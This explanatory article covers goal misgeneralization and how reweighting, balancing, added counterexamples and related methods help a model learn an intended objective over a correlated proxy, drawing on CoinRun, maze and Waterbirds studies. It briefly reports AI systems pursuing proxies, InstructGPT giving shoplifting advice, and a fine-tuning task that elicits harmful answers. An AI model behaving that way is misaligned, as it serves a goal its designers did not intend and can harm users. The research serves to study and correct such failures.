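# Reweighting training data to separate an intended objective from a correlated proxy

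## What does it mean to learn a proxy, and how could changing the data prevent it?

Several rules may fit a machine-learning model's training cases equally well. One is the intended objective, which is what the designers want the model to pursue or predict. Another may be a proxy, a feature or goal that agrees with the intended objective on most or all training cases but can differ from it elsewhere. A model that has learned the proxy performs well until it is used on cases where the two differ. The problem affects image classifiers, game-playing agents and language models. One family of remedies adjusts the training data by giving some cases more weight, changing how often they appear, or adding new cases where the objective and the proxy differ.

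The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple platform video game. The agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward, worth 10, only for reaching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by reward) on levels where the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Going to the coin and going right require the same moves in every such level. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

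A training level with the coin in the middle would have been a counterexample, a training case in which the intended objective and the proxy require different behaviour. This agent encountered none during training. Its failure is an instance of goal misgeneralization, in which a trained agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a proxy instead of the intended objective.

An agent that has learned a proxy competently pursues the wrong goal, whereas an agent that has simply broken down can't act competently at all. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows both failures in a single agent. Its task was to visit coloured spheres in a certain order, and in training a partner bot that knew the order often led the way. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. When they swapped in a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order,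 the agent followed it capably around every obstacle and scored far worse than an agent moving at random, even though it could observe the penalties it was collecting.

Shah and colleagues use "pursue" to mean only that the model's behaviour is consistent with some goal, whether or not the network represents one. They also require that the model be able to do the intended task in the new setting, or learn it there with a little tuning. Otherwise, the failure is simply a lack of ability.

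Their smallest example involves no neural network. An assistant learns to book flights from two of Alice's past choices. She prefers cheap flights, dislikes flying at night and strongly dislikes stops, and both times she took the only non-stop flight available, which was overnight. A scoring rule with weights of −1 for cost, −5 for stops and −3 for night flights reproduces both choices. So does a rule with weights of 1, −5 and 2, but it would make the assistant seek out expensive night flights. The assistant can learn from Alice's past choices that she avoids stops, but not how she feels about cost or night flights. Seeing her choose a cheap non-stop day flight over an expensive non-stop night flight would rule out the second set of weights.

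Where the data leave such a gap, the outcome depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a model and its training method to settle on some solutions rather than others. Langosco and colleagues expected models to learn the proxy when it rests on simpler features than the intended objective or gives more frequent feedback during learning. Changing the data can only make the proxy score badly enough in training that this bias no longer determines what the model learns; it does not remove the bias.

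### Why this is not a wrong reward

The coin game had the right reward. In every training and test level, the agent earned reward only for getting the coin. Langosco and colleagues point out that a model with a badly specified reward does something unintended and still scores highly, while a misgeneralizing agent scores poorly on the reward it was trained on. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly distinguishes incorrect specifications from underspecified ones.

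This distinction matters because reweighting can only fix the second kind of fault. Suppose the game had mistakenly given a reward of 10 for touching the end wall. Levels with the coin in the middle would still reward touching the wall, so giving those levels more weight would teach the wrong objective faster. All the methods below therefore need correct labels or rewards on the counterexamples. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) state this assumption explicitly in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, and acknowledge that a designer's reward may well be wrong in rare situations.

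In practice the two faults can be hard to tell apart. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI tuned on human preferences, once answered a question about shoplifting with detailed advice. Shah and colleagues speculated that its tuning had included few harmful questions and so had never contradicted the proxy "give an informative answer". But the human raters were told to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred such answers, in which case the feedback itself was at fault.

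### One dataset, changed three ways

We start with a classifier because the arithmetic is simpler than for an agent. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a benchmark called Waterbirds by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds of water or land. The label is the kind of bird (waterbird or landbird), and the proxy is the background, which usually matches the bird. Suppose a dataset of the same form has 1,000 photographs. They fall into four groups, one for each combination of label and proxy value.

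| Group | Original cases | Importance weight | Weighted total | Balanced subset | With new counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 490 | 0.51 | 250 | 10 | 490 |
| Landbird on land | 490 | 0.51 | 250 | 10 | 490 |
| Waterbird on land | 10 | 25 | 250 | 10 | 490 |
| Landbird on water | 10 | 25 | 250 | 10 | 490 |
| All | 1,000 | | 1,000 | 40 | 1,960 |

A classifier that looks only at the background gets only the 20 mismatched photographs wrong, an error rate of 2%. Suppose another looks only at the bird and misjudges it 5% of the time, whatever the background. Ordinary training (empirical risk minimisation) minimises the average loss with every case weighted equally, and the background classifier is better on that measure.

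An importance weight multiplies a case's loss. Ideally, it is the case's probability under the target distribution divided by its probability under the training distribution. If the target is a world where all four groups are equally common, each has a target probability of 0.25. The matched groups then get a weight of 0.25/0.49, or about 0.51, and the mismatched groups get 0.25/0.01 = 25. The 20 counterexamples now carry half of the total weight. The background classifier's weighted error rises to 50% while the bird classifier's stays at 5%, so their ranking reverses. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) used one over the group's share as the weight, which multiplies every weight here by four and changes nothing else.

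The justification is a short identity. Write p(z) for the probability of a case z in training, q(z) for its probability in the target, and ℓ(z) for the loss of some fixed model on it. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{p}\!\left[\frac{q(z)}{p(z)}\,\ell(z)\right]=\sum_z p(z)\,\frac{q(z)}{p(z)}\,\ell(z)=\sum_z q(z)\,\ell(z)=\mathbb{E}_{q}[\ell(z)].$$

The training probability cancels, so the weighted training loss is an unbiased estimate of the target loss. This holds only if p(z) is above zero wherever q(z) is, and only for a model fixed in advance. Once training has fitted the model to these same cases, its weighted loss on them may be far below its target loss.

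Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, trace this weighting to importance sampling, a numerical technique from around 1950. Its classical form for learning comes from Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). Covariate shift means that the mix of inputs changes between training and use while the relation between input and label stays the same. Shimodaira showed that, given enough data, the ratio q/p is the best weight when the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters matches the truth. If some setting does match, equal weights are best. Weights therefore matter when a model has to be less accurate on some inputs to be more accurate on others, as in the choice between the two bird classifiers.

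Large weights also make estimates less stable. Because 20 photographs carry half the total weight, the weighted set is about as informative as 78 equally weighted cases, its effective sample size. Kimura and Hino describe softer schemes, including one that raises each weight to a power between 0 and 1, accepting some bias in return for stability. With a power of one half, 25 becomes 5 and 0.51 becomes about 0.71. The background classifier's weighted error is then 12.5%, still clearly worse than 5%, so the ranking in this example stays the same even after considerable softening.

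Balancing changes how often cases appear, so that the proxy no longer predicts the label. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared two versions in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. One changes the probability of drawing each training case so that, on average, each batch contains equal numbers from every group. In expectation, this gives the same loss as weighting. The other discards cases at random until every group is as small as the smallest, which leaves 40 of the 1,000 photographs. The real Waterbirds training set has groups of 3,498, 1,057, 184 and 56, so the same rule keeps 224 of 4,795 pictures. In the remaining subset, the background does not help predict the type of bird, but the model loses what it could have learned about birds from the discarded pictures.

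Both methods depend on the 20 mismatched photographs already in the dataset. If all ten waterbirds on land are gulls, no choice of weights can add a duck on land. Adding counterexamples brings in new information, and smaller additions than the one in the table's last column also have an effect. With 32 new mismatched photographs, the background classifier's error rises above 5% under unweighted training.

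Someone has to obtain the new cases, though, and know which kinds to look for. Shah and colleagues think the core difficulty with this remedy is anticipating all the relevant kinds of diversity. Weighting by group has a milder version of this problem, since it needs a record of each training photograph's background.

For agents, the same distinctions apply to game levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level "non-distinguishing" if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal, so the level can never provide evidence against the proxy. In a "distinguishing" level, some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short on the true goal by more than a set amount. They describe the danger as a shift from training with a small share of distinguishing levels to deployment with a large one. The bird table shows the same kind of shift, from 2% counterexamples in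 training to 50% in the target.

### Testing for reliance on a proxy

A test set drawn in the same way as the training data is little help in detecting a learned proxy, since the background classifier would score 98% on it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar weakness in current benchmarks, where multiple-choice formats often let models reach correct answers by shortcuts, which inflates their scores. A conflict test addresses this by evaluating the model on cases where the intended objective and the proxy lead to different answers, to see which one its behaviour follows.

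The usual measure for classifiers is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. The background classifier scores zero. Real networks are less extreme, but their worst-group accuracy can still be far below their average. In experiments published in 2019 by Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, ordinary training gave 97.3% average accuracy on Waterbirds and 60.0% on the worst group. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits where the label was hair colour and the proxy was gender, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training portraits showed blond men.

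A model that relies on the proxy should have high accuracy in the groups where label and proxy agree and low accuracy in those where they conflict. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the field, therefore lists accuracy on the conflicting groups alone as a separate measure. A low score on one group is not enough to show that the model relies on the proxy, because that group may be harder for other reasons, such as noisier labels.

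Sometimes the training data contain no conflicting cases, and the tester has to build them, as with the randomly placed coin and the misleading partner bot. Such tests need a control, because an agent running right will sometimes hit the coin by accident. Langosco and colleagues therefore also measured how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. The results can still be ambiguous, since an agent that ignores the coin might be heading right or heading for the end wall. Telling which requires a further test that separates the two.

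Conflict cases need to be built well, as the best-known conflict test in vision shows. In 2019 Geirhos and colleagues combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, and reported that standard image networks mostly named the texture while people named the shape. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) describes the benchmark as 1,280 such images, scored by dividing the number of shape answers by the total number of shape and texture answers. The score ignores answers that match neither cue, so a model that recognises very little can receive the same score as one that recognises nearly everything.

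Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, found further faults. The texture filled the background as well as the object, and it carried fragments of the other object's outline. They instead removed one cue at a time and measured the loss of accuracy. A standard network kept 80% of its original accuracy when they suppressed texture. When they scrambled local shape, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%.

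The two kinds of test measure different things. According to *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026), a conflict test measures which cue dominates when cues disagree, but ordinary recognition may depend on those cues in quite different proportions. Goal misgeneralization happens when the objective and the proxy disagree, so the conflict test is the right one for judging whether reweighting has worked, provided the test cases separate the two.

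## Can reweighting help if the goal and the proxy always coincide?

No. If the intended objective and the proxy give the same output on every training case, every set of weights gives them the same loss. Write f for the rule that follows the intended objective, g for the rule that follows the proxy, and wᵢ for the weight on training case i, which has input xᵢ and label yᵢ. The proof takes three lines:

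$$\begin{aligned}
f(x_i)&=g(x_i) &&\text{for every training case } i,\\
\ell(f(x_i),y_i)&=\ell(g(x_i),y_i) &&\text{for every training case } i,\\
\sum_i w_i\,\ell(f(x_i),y_i)&=\sum_i w_i\,\ell(g(x_i),y_i) &&\text{for any weights } w_i.
\end{aligned}$$

The same argument applies to resampling and discarding, since drawing a case twice gives it a weight of 2 and discarding it gives it a weight of 0. It also applies to agents, because two policies that earn the same reward in every training level earn the same average reward no matter how often each level appears.

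Now take the 1,000 bird photographs again, but suppose that every background matches its bird.

| Group | Cases | Training share | Target share | Importance weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 500 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Landbird on land | 500 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Waterbird on land | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25/0, undefined |
| Landbird on water | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25/0, undefined |

Every photograph in the training set gets a weight of 0.5, so weighted training is ordinary training with the loss halved. The background classifier now makes no training errors, while the bird classifier still misjudges 5% of the photographs. The background classifier's weighted error is zero whatever the weights, so the bird classifier can at best match it, and only if all its mistakes get a weight of zero.

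The identity behind importance weights fails here because it requires every kind of case found in the target to occur in training with nonzero probability, a condition called overlap. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, proved that without overlap the expected weighted loss is always too low, because the missing part of the target adds nothing to the sum. If the shortfall differs between models, it can change their ranking. In the bird example, the background classifier has a weighted error of 0% and a target error of 50%, while the bird classifier has a weighted error of 2.5% and a target error of 5%, so the weighted error ranks the worse classifier first.

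Weighting can still succeed by luck. Fang and colleagues drew points from a square divided into four smaller squares, with training data only in the two on the left. Importance weighting also classified the right-hand side well in one arrangement of the two classes, but failed completely there in another. The weights had no bearing on the right-hand side in either case, so the result depended on how the boundary learned on the left happened to continue. The researchers addressed this by adding labelled cases from the missing region directly to training, in this example one in each empty square.

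Filtering can remove every example in which the goal and the proxy differ. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a set of restaurant reviews filtered to keep only positive reviews that mentioned ambiance and negative ones that did not. A language model trained on such reviews learned to predict a positive verdict whenever a review mentioned ambiance. The filtering left 4,038 reviews for training and set aside 4,279 counterexamples for testing. Reweighting the training reviews cannot replace those counterexamples, because the training set has none to upweight.

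Even when weights cannot change which rules fit the data, they can affect which of those rules the model learns, because training adjusts the model in many small steps and the weights change those steps. Suppose fog hides the background in some of the matched photographs. Giving those photographs more weight could make the background harder to learn from, and so make the model more likely to rely on the bird. But whoever chose those weights would already have to know that the background was the proxy. Someone who instead upweighted photographs of distant, tiny birds could make the model more likely to rely on the background, and would not see the mistake in the training loss.

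### Which rule does the model learn?

When the goal and the proxy always coincide in the training data, which one the network relies on depends largely on which is easier to learn. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* with images of simple geometric shapes. In training, an object's colour, shape, size and orientation all predicted the label perfectly. In testing, the researchers mixed the features so that each could indicate a different label.

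All three kinds of network the researchers tried almost always followed colour. Two of the three did no better than chance when the researchers scored any other feature as the correct answer. Ten training runs from different random starting points produced nearly the same ranking of features. When the researchers removed colour from the predictive features, the networks relied on size instead.

Scimeca and colleagues explain this by the fact that far more settings of a network's parameters implement the colour rule than the shape rule, which makes training more likely to arrive at a colour solution. They connect this difference to the length of each rule's shortest description. *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019) offers a related explanation, that a network learns whichever solution it can reach in fewer training iterations.

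*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes how well a feature predicts the label from how available it is to the network. Changing a feature's availability in naturalistic images changed how much vision models relied on it. Reweighting instead makes the proxy a worse predictor of the label. It can't do this when the proxy and the objective both predict every label perfectly, because there are no examples where the proxy fails to give more weight to.

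The feature that is easier to learn may not match any category a person would use. In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, an agent trained to reach a yellow line later went to a yellow gem rather than a red line, apparently because it had learned colour and ignored shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the task in a smaller maze, trained over 1,000 agents and evaluated them on more than 10 million episodes.

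The researchers began with 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, which set the network's starting parameters and the training levels. Most agents chose the yellow gem over the red line. But when the researchers made the line green, many of the same agents chose the line, while others still chose the gem. Both groups navigated the maze competently.

The explanation is that the agent receives an image as three separate grids of red, green and blue brightness. Yellow is bright in both the red and the green grid, so an agent can find the yellow line through either one. Ramanauskas and Şimşek concluded that the agents had chosen between these channels arbitrarily. In a version with black backgrounds, an agent's choice between a green and a red line accounted for 56% of the variation in its choice between the gem and the red line. They had expected a closer fit, and at least one agent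 may have learned something about shape.

They then trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which shows up in all three channels. Exactly one strongly favoured a white gem over a yellow line while still navigating well. A developer who trained and tested a handful of agents would probably never see such an agent.

These results seem to conflict with the stable ranking that Scimeca and colleagues found. This is probably because colour was much easier than shape in their images, so the starting point hardly mattered, whereas the red and green channels are about equally easy. The ranking also varies between tasks. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that shape usually had more influence than colour in their mazes.

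### Earlier goals and distractors

Brown and Young trained agents to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents then had a second training stage with a different goal. The main analysis covers 108 agents, each with its own training history. The researchers tested every agent in 276 kinds of maze, each with a different pair of objects, and recorded which object the agent reached first.

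The agents' choices were fairly consistent. A single score for each object, fitted to three quarters of an agent's pairings, predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the rest. Colour and shape always coincided in the goal object during training, but they did not influence the agents' later choices equally. An agent trained on a red cross mostly sought out crosses, while one trained on a red diamond mostly sought out red objects. Black had the least influence of any feature, probably because the maze walls were also black.

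Agents stayed attracted to features of earlier goals. After training on a blue diamond and then a red cross, an agent still sought out blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's response to that feature, and the agent learned much less about the new one. For example, an agent trained on two red goals with different shapes became strongly attracted to red but only weakly attracted to the second shape. The order of the stages therefore mattered when goals shared a feature, though a model that ignored order predicted the agents' choices nearly as well overall.

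This gives designers some influence over a tie, but that influence may not last. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) reports that image networks relied less on texture if texture was a poor predictor early in training. Later training on data where texture predicted the label well quickly erased the benefit. Degrading the images was often not enough to reduce reliance on texture if texture still predicted the label.

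Brown and Young also trained 190 agents with distractors in the maze, objects that differed from the goal and carried no reward. A well-chosen distractor separates the goal from the proxy in a level where they would otherwise coincide. If the goal is a red cross and the distractor is a blue cross, an agent that heads for any cross will sometimes go to the wrong one and lose 0.1 in reward for each wasted step.

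Their mathematical model of the agents shows how this breaks the tie. It assigns a value to each colour and shape, and from these it computes the probability that the agent reaches the goal, $P_g$, the distractor, $P_d$, or neither, $P_0$. Each training step raises the values of the goal's features in proportion to $1-P_g$ and lowers those of the distractor's features in proportion to $P_d$. If we ignore interactions between features, the changes are proportional to

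$$\text{red: } 1-P_g,\qquad \text{blue: } -P_d,\qquad \text{cross: } 1-P_g-P_d=P_0.$$

Once the agent nearly always reaches one of the two objects, $P_0$ is close to zero, and the value of "cross" stops rising while the value of "red" keeps rising. If the distractor were a green ring, which shares neither feature with the goal, the two values would rise together and remain tied.

Brown and Young fitted the model to agents trained without distractors, then used it to predict the choices of agents trained with them. The average mismatch (KL divergence) was 0.154, against 0.366 for a guess that treated all outcomes as equally likely. But they used only one random seed per agent and one kind of network. Because the seed mattered so much in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's experiments, the averages over many agents are more reliable than the behaviour of any one agent.

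### What outside information can break the tie?

The most direct answer is a labelled counterexample, though a network may simply memorise a single exception.

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, proposed DivDis, a method that works with very few labels. It needs the fully correlated training set, which they illustrate with cows on grass and camels on sand, and a second set of unlabelled cases from the target distribution, where the objective and proxy sometimes differ.

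In the first stage, DivDis trains one network with two or more output layers, called heads. All heads must fit the training labels and give statistically independent answers on the unlabelled target images. One head may then learn to recognise the animal and another the background. In the second stage, a person labels a few target images on which the heads disagree most, such as a cow in the desert, and keeps the head that classifies the most of them correctly.

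The training loss for heads $f_1,\dots,f_N$ is

$$\sum_i L_{\text{train}}(f_i)+\lambda_1\sum_{i\ne j} I(f_i,f_j)+\lambda_2\sum_i R(f_i).$$

Here $L_{\text{train}}$ is the ordinary loss on the labelled data. $I$ is the mutual information between two heads' answers on the target images, which is zero when knowing one head's answer doesn't help predict the other's. $R$ keeps a head from giving the same answer for every image, and the two λs set the strengths of $I$ and $R$.

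Making the heads' answers independent works better than making them disagree, because a head that always gave the opposite answer to the background head would disagree with it everywhere and still depend only on the background. If all four bird groups are equally common in the target data, perfect bird and background classifiers agree on half of the photographs. Each of the four combinations of answers has probability 1/4, which is the product of the two answers' separate probabilities (1/2 × 1/2), so the classifiers' mutual information is zero.

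Choosing between heads takes few labels because there are only a few heads to choose from. Lee and colleagues showed that 2 ln(2N/δ)/Δ² randomly chosen target labels are enough to pick the best of N heads with probability at least 1 − δ, where Δ is the gap in error rate between the best head and the runner-up. For two heads with target errors of 5% and 50%, 44 labels give 95% confidence. Labelling only the images where the heads disagree usually takes fewer labels, and in some experiments one was enough.

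Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on three benchmarks after removing every counterexample from the training sets. They used Waterbirds, CelebA (the celebrity portraits) with several pairs of label and proxy, and MultiNLI. In MultiNLI, a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the proxy is the presence of negation words such as "never". They compared DivDis with ordinary training and two methods that put more weight on difficult cases. Just Train Twice upweights the cases that a first model got wrong, and Group DRO concentrates on the group with the highest loss. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

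| Training set without counterexamples | Random guessing | Ordinary training | Just Train Twice | Group DRO | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 50.0 | 7.0 | 26.5 | 47.1 | 82.4 |
| CelebA (open mouth, proxy lipstick) | 50.0 | 57.0 | 51.2 | 59.3 | 85.6 |
| CelebA (attractiveness, proxy smiling) | 50.0 | 41.1 | 59.8 | 61.3 | 68.5 |
| MultiNLI | 33.3 | 22.8 | 40.5 | 39.8 | 71.5 |

Lee and colleagues were not surprised that the two upweighting methods did badly, since both need minority examples to upweight. Group DRO still scored far above ordinary training on Waterbirds, though worse than chance. Changing the training procedure can evidently lead to a different rule even without counterexamples. On another CelebA pair, with wavy hair as the label and high cheekbones as the proxy, Group DRO reached 83.7%, compared with 71.9% for ordinary training and 67.1% for DivDis.

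The comparison favours DivDis in one respect, because the other methods never saw the unlabelled target images. A second experiment gave rival methods labelled target cases to train on, and DivDis with 4 labels still did better than two of those methods with 128. DivDis's advantage came from the pressure to disagree. Training two separate networks without that pressure and picking the better one reached only 36.0% on Waterbirds, presumably because both had learned the background.

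### How much do these methods assume?

DivDis needs counterexamples in the unlabelled data instead of the labelled data. If no waterbird appears on land in the target set either, a head that uses the bird and a head that uses the background will agree on every image, and DivDis cannot separate them. In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) measured how sensitive DivDis is to this by varying how often the proxy gave the right answer in the unlabelled data.

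DivDis worked best when the proxy was right half the time. D-BAT, a similar method that trains each new rule to contradict the earlier ones, worked best when the proxy was always wrong. At other rates, accuracy fell by as much as 30 percentage points. A developer who cannot label the target data may have no good way to tell how often the proxy is right on it.

Requiring rules to disagree also leaves many wrong rules available. Suppose two unlabelled photographs both show waterbirds. Three rules might answer "landbird, landbird", "landbird, waterbird" and "waterbird, landbird". Any two of them agree on at most one photograph, so they are diverse, but none gets more than one right. Benoit and colleagues proved more generally that nearly twice as many diverse rules as there are target cases can all do no better than chance.

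Such methods therefore still depend on the network's inductive bias to supply a sensible alternative. On fully correlated Waterbirds and on a dataset of household objects, moving from the best pretrained network to the second best lowered scores by 10 to 20 points. Adding heads to DivDis did not make up the loss. With the second-best network, its best head scored 49.4% on Waterbirds when there were two heads and 48.4% when there were five. These figures assume that someone always picks the best head, so better labelling in the second stage could not have improved them.

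A person's knowledge of the task can replace the target labels. Lee and colleagues trained two heads on images that joined a handwritten digit to a picture of a car or truck, with digit and vehicle always matched. Heat maps of the image regions behind each answer showed that one head used the digit and the other used the vehicle. Anyone who knew that the vehicle was the intended feature could choose the right head from the heat maps for a single training image.

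In *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (2025), Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning, which applies such knowledge during training. They look for directions in a language model's internal activations that correspond to an unwanted concept, then remove those directions while the model trains on the new task, so it has to fit the data some other way. One experiment used a narrow task that normally makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The method cut those harmful answers about tenfold without changing the training data. It needs no counterexamples, but someone has to recognise the unwanted concept in the activations, and removing it must leave the intended one usable.

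## Which misgeneralizing agents have been corrected by changing their training data?

Researchers have corrected a few game-playing agents by training them on counterexamples. The CoinRun agent needed only a few, but a similar agent in a maze kept using its proxy even when researchers changed its training levels much more. The explanations for this difference are still partly guesswork.

CoinRun was one of four experiments in which Langosco and colleagues first demonstrated goal misgeneralization in 2022. All four used games from Procgen, a benchmark with randomly generated levels. The agents saw only the screen, and by default they trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps.

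| Game | Intended objective | Likely proxy | Training levels | Test levels | Behaviour in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Reach the coin | Move right | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin anywhere | Usually ran past the coin to the end |
| Maze with cheese | Reach the cheese | Go to the upper right corner | Cheese in that corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the corner |
| Maze with a line | Reach the yellow line | Reach something yellow | One yellow line, placed at random | A red line and a yellow gem | Chose the gem 89% of the time |
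| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected every key before opening the last chest |

The 89% figure comes from 102 trials and excludes those where the agent had to cross the red line to reach the gem. Choosing the gem is a mistake only if the designer wanted lines rather than yellow things. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the preference can change with the random seed.

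In the game Keys and Chests, an agent is rewarded only for opening chests, and each chest takes one key to open. Keys were scarce in the training levels, so an agent could do well by collecting every key it found. In the test levels, half the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the level trying to reach the pictures of its collected keys at the top of the screen.

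Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable to test whether the CoinRun agent was moving right or heading for the wall. The agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. The network also contains a critic, which estimates future reward and guides the training of the part that chooses moves. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. So the two parts had learned different proxies: moving right for the part that chooses moves, and reaching the wall for the critic. A coin in the middle of the level contradicts both proxies, but a coin beyond a passable wall would contradict only the critic's.

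### Moving the coin and moving the cheese

Langosco and colleagues tried changing the data in two of the games. In CoinRun, they trained agents with different shares of levels that had a randomly placed coin, then tested them all on such levels. A share of 2% greatly reduced misgeneralization, and larger shares reduced it further. With 100,000 training levels, 2% is 2,000 levels, so the agent still had many counterexamples to learn from.

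The control with an invisible coin estimates how often an agent indifferent to coins would fail. Even the agent trained without any randomly placed coins failed less often than that, so the coin evidently had some effect on its route, though not enough for it to collect coins reliably.

The researchers separately counted capability failures, runs in which the agent died or got stuck without reaching either the coin or the end of the level. Without this count, an agent that had become too clumsy to reach the end would seem to misgeneralize less. An early version of the graph appeared in a blog post by jbkjr and Langosco (2021), *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*. A commenter there, adamShimi, read it as showing that 2% random coins cut misgeneralization to about a third, while capability failures became more common as the share of random coins grew. adamShimi guessed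 that some agents had learned that running right was not enough but had not become skilled enough to do anything better.

The step from 0% to 2% matters most for reweighting, because weights can't add a kind of level that the training data lacks. Raising the share above 2% looks more like reweighting, since it makes the same kind of level more common. But the higher shares also added new layouts, whereas a weight of 10 on the original 2,000 levels would only have repeated them.

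In the maze, Langosco and colleagues varied the size of the upper-right region where the cheese could appear during training, from 1 to 16. Agents trained with larger regions did better on mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. But they still used location as a proxy until the region was quite large, which the researchers found somewhat surprising.

If the cheese is equally likely to be on any square of a four-by-four region in the corner of the maze, it is on the corner square in only one maze out of sixteen. The rule "go to the corner square" is then wrong in about 94% of training mazes, compared with at most 2% of CoinRun levels for "go to the end".

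### Why did the coin need so few counterexamples?

One likely reason is that the random coins could appear anywhere the test coins could, so the CoinRun agent trained on the same kinds of level it would later face. In the maze task, though, the cheese never left its region during training. An agent that ran to the upper right and then looked around for cheese would succeed in every training maze, however many there were, but fail when the cheese was at the bottom left. Enlarging the region replaces one proxy with a slightly more complicated one that still fits all the training data.

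But coverage can't be the whole explanation. Shah and colleagues trained a CoinRun agent with the coin only in the right-hand 20% of each level. The agent learned to collect the coin wherever it was, while still dodging monsters and obstacles, although it could have learned to run most of the way and then look for a coin. In a maze similar to Langosco's, however, Abdel Sadek and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere, and ordinary training still needed about 10% of levels to be like this.

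The games also differ in what the agent sees. CoinRun's picture scrolls as the agent moves, so a coin near the end of a level looks much like a coin in the middle. The maze fits on one screen, so cheese in the corner and cheese elsewhere appear in different parts of the picture. What an agent learns in one location may therefore transfer to other locations more easily for coins than for cheese. This is conjecture, and testing it would require a version of CoinRun that shows the whole level at once.

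Langosco and colleagues discounted future reward by a factor of 0.999 per step, so a 20-step detour on the way to the cheese reduces the reward's value by only about 2%. This gives the maze agent only a weak incentive to look for the cheese from the start. But an agent that misses the coin in 2% of CoinRun levels also loses about 2% of its average reward, so the size of the penalty does not explain the difference between the two games.

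The proposals about simplicity are also inconclusive. jbkjr and Langosco suggested that both agents preferred their proxies because these required only simple actions, such as always moving right. The commenter adamShimi replied that finding the corner of a maze is much more complicated than that, and guessed that a proxy only slightly simpler than the goal might take fewer counterexamples to correct. adamShimi noted that CoinRun does not fit this guess well, because "move right" is far simpler than "find the coin", yet the agent unlearned it quickly.

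In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) studied the cheese maze again and offered three possible explanations for why agents there learn to go to a location. The location may be simpler to learn, the cheese may not stand out enough, or the input may show position more clearly than objects. They did not test these explanations separately.

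### When is more variety enough?

The CoinRun agent learned to handle new obstacles by training on 100,000 varied Procgen levels, but the coin was at the end of every level. Langosco and colleagues concluded that preventing goal misgeneralization takes a different kind of diversity than learning to handle new obstacles does.

In another of Shah and colleagues' games, longer training episodes provided data that separated the intended objective from the proxy. The agent moves around a grid, earning 1 point for each apple and losing 1 whenever a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, each of which destroys one monster on contact. The intended objective is to score points, and the proxy is to collect shields. The researchers trained some agents in 25-step episodes and others in 100-step episodes, then watched both kinds for 200 steps.

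The agents trained on short episodes kept collecting large numbers of shields after the last monster was gone, while those trained on long episodes switched almost entirely to apples. Presumably the short episodes usually ended while monsters were still around and shields were still useful. Running the game for longer added a situation in which shields were useless, so the researchers did not have to design a special level for it.

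Other kinds of variety in the training data can fail to separate the objective from the proxy. In the game with coloured spheres, the partner that knew the right order dropped out at random during training episodes, so the agent practised playing without it. These absences made the proxy unavailable but did not penalise following a partner that was present, and the agent later followed one that visited the spheres in the wrong order. A counterexample to the proxy would have required a partner that made mistakes during training.

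*How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar case with Gopher, a DeepMind language model. The researchers wanted Gopher to evaluate expressions such as x + y − 3, asking the user for the value of any unknown variable. Its prompt contained ten worked examples, each with two unknowns. Gopher did well with one or three unknowns, but when there were none, it still asked a question such as "What's 6?" before answering.

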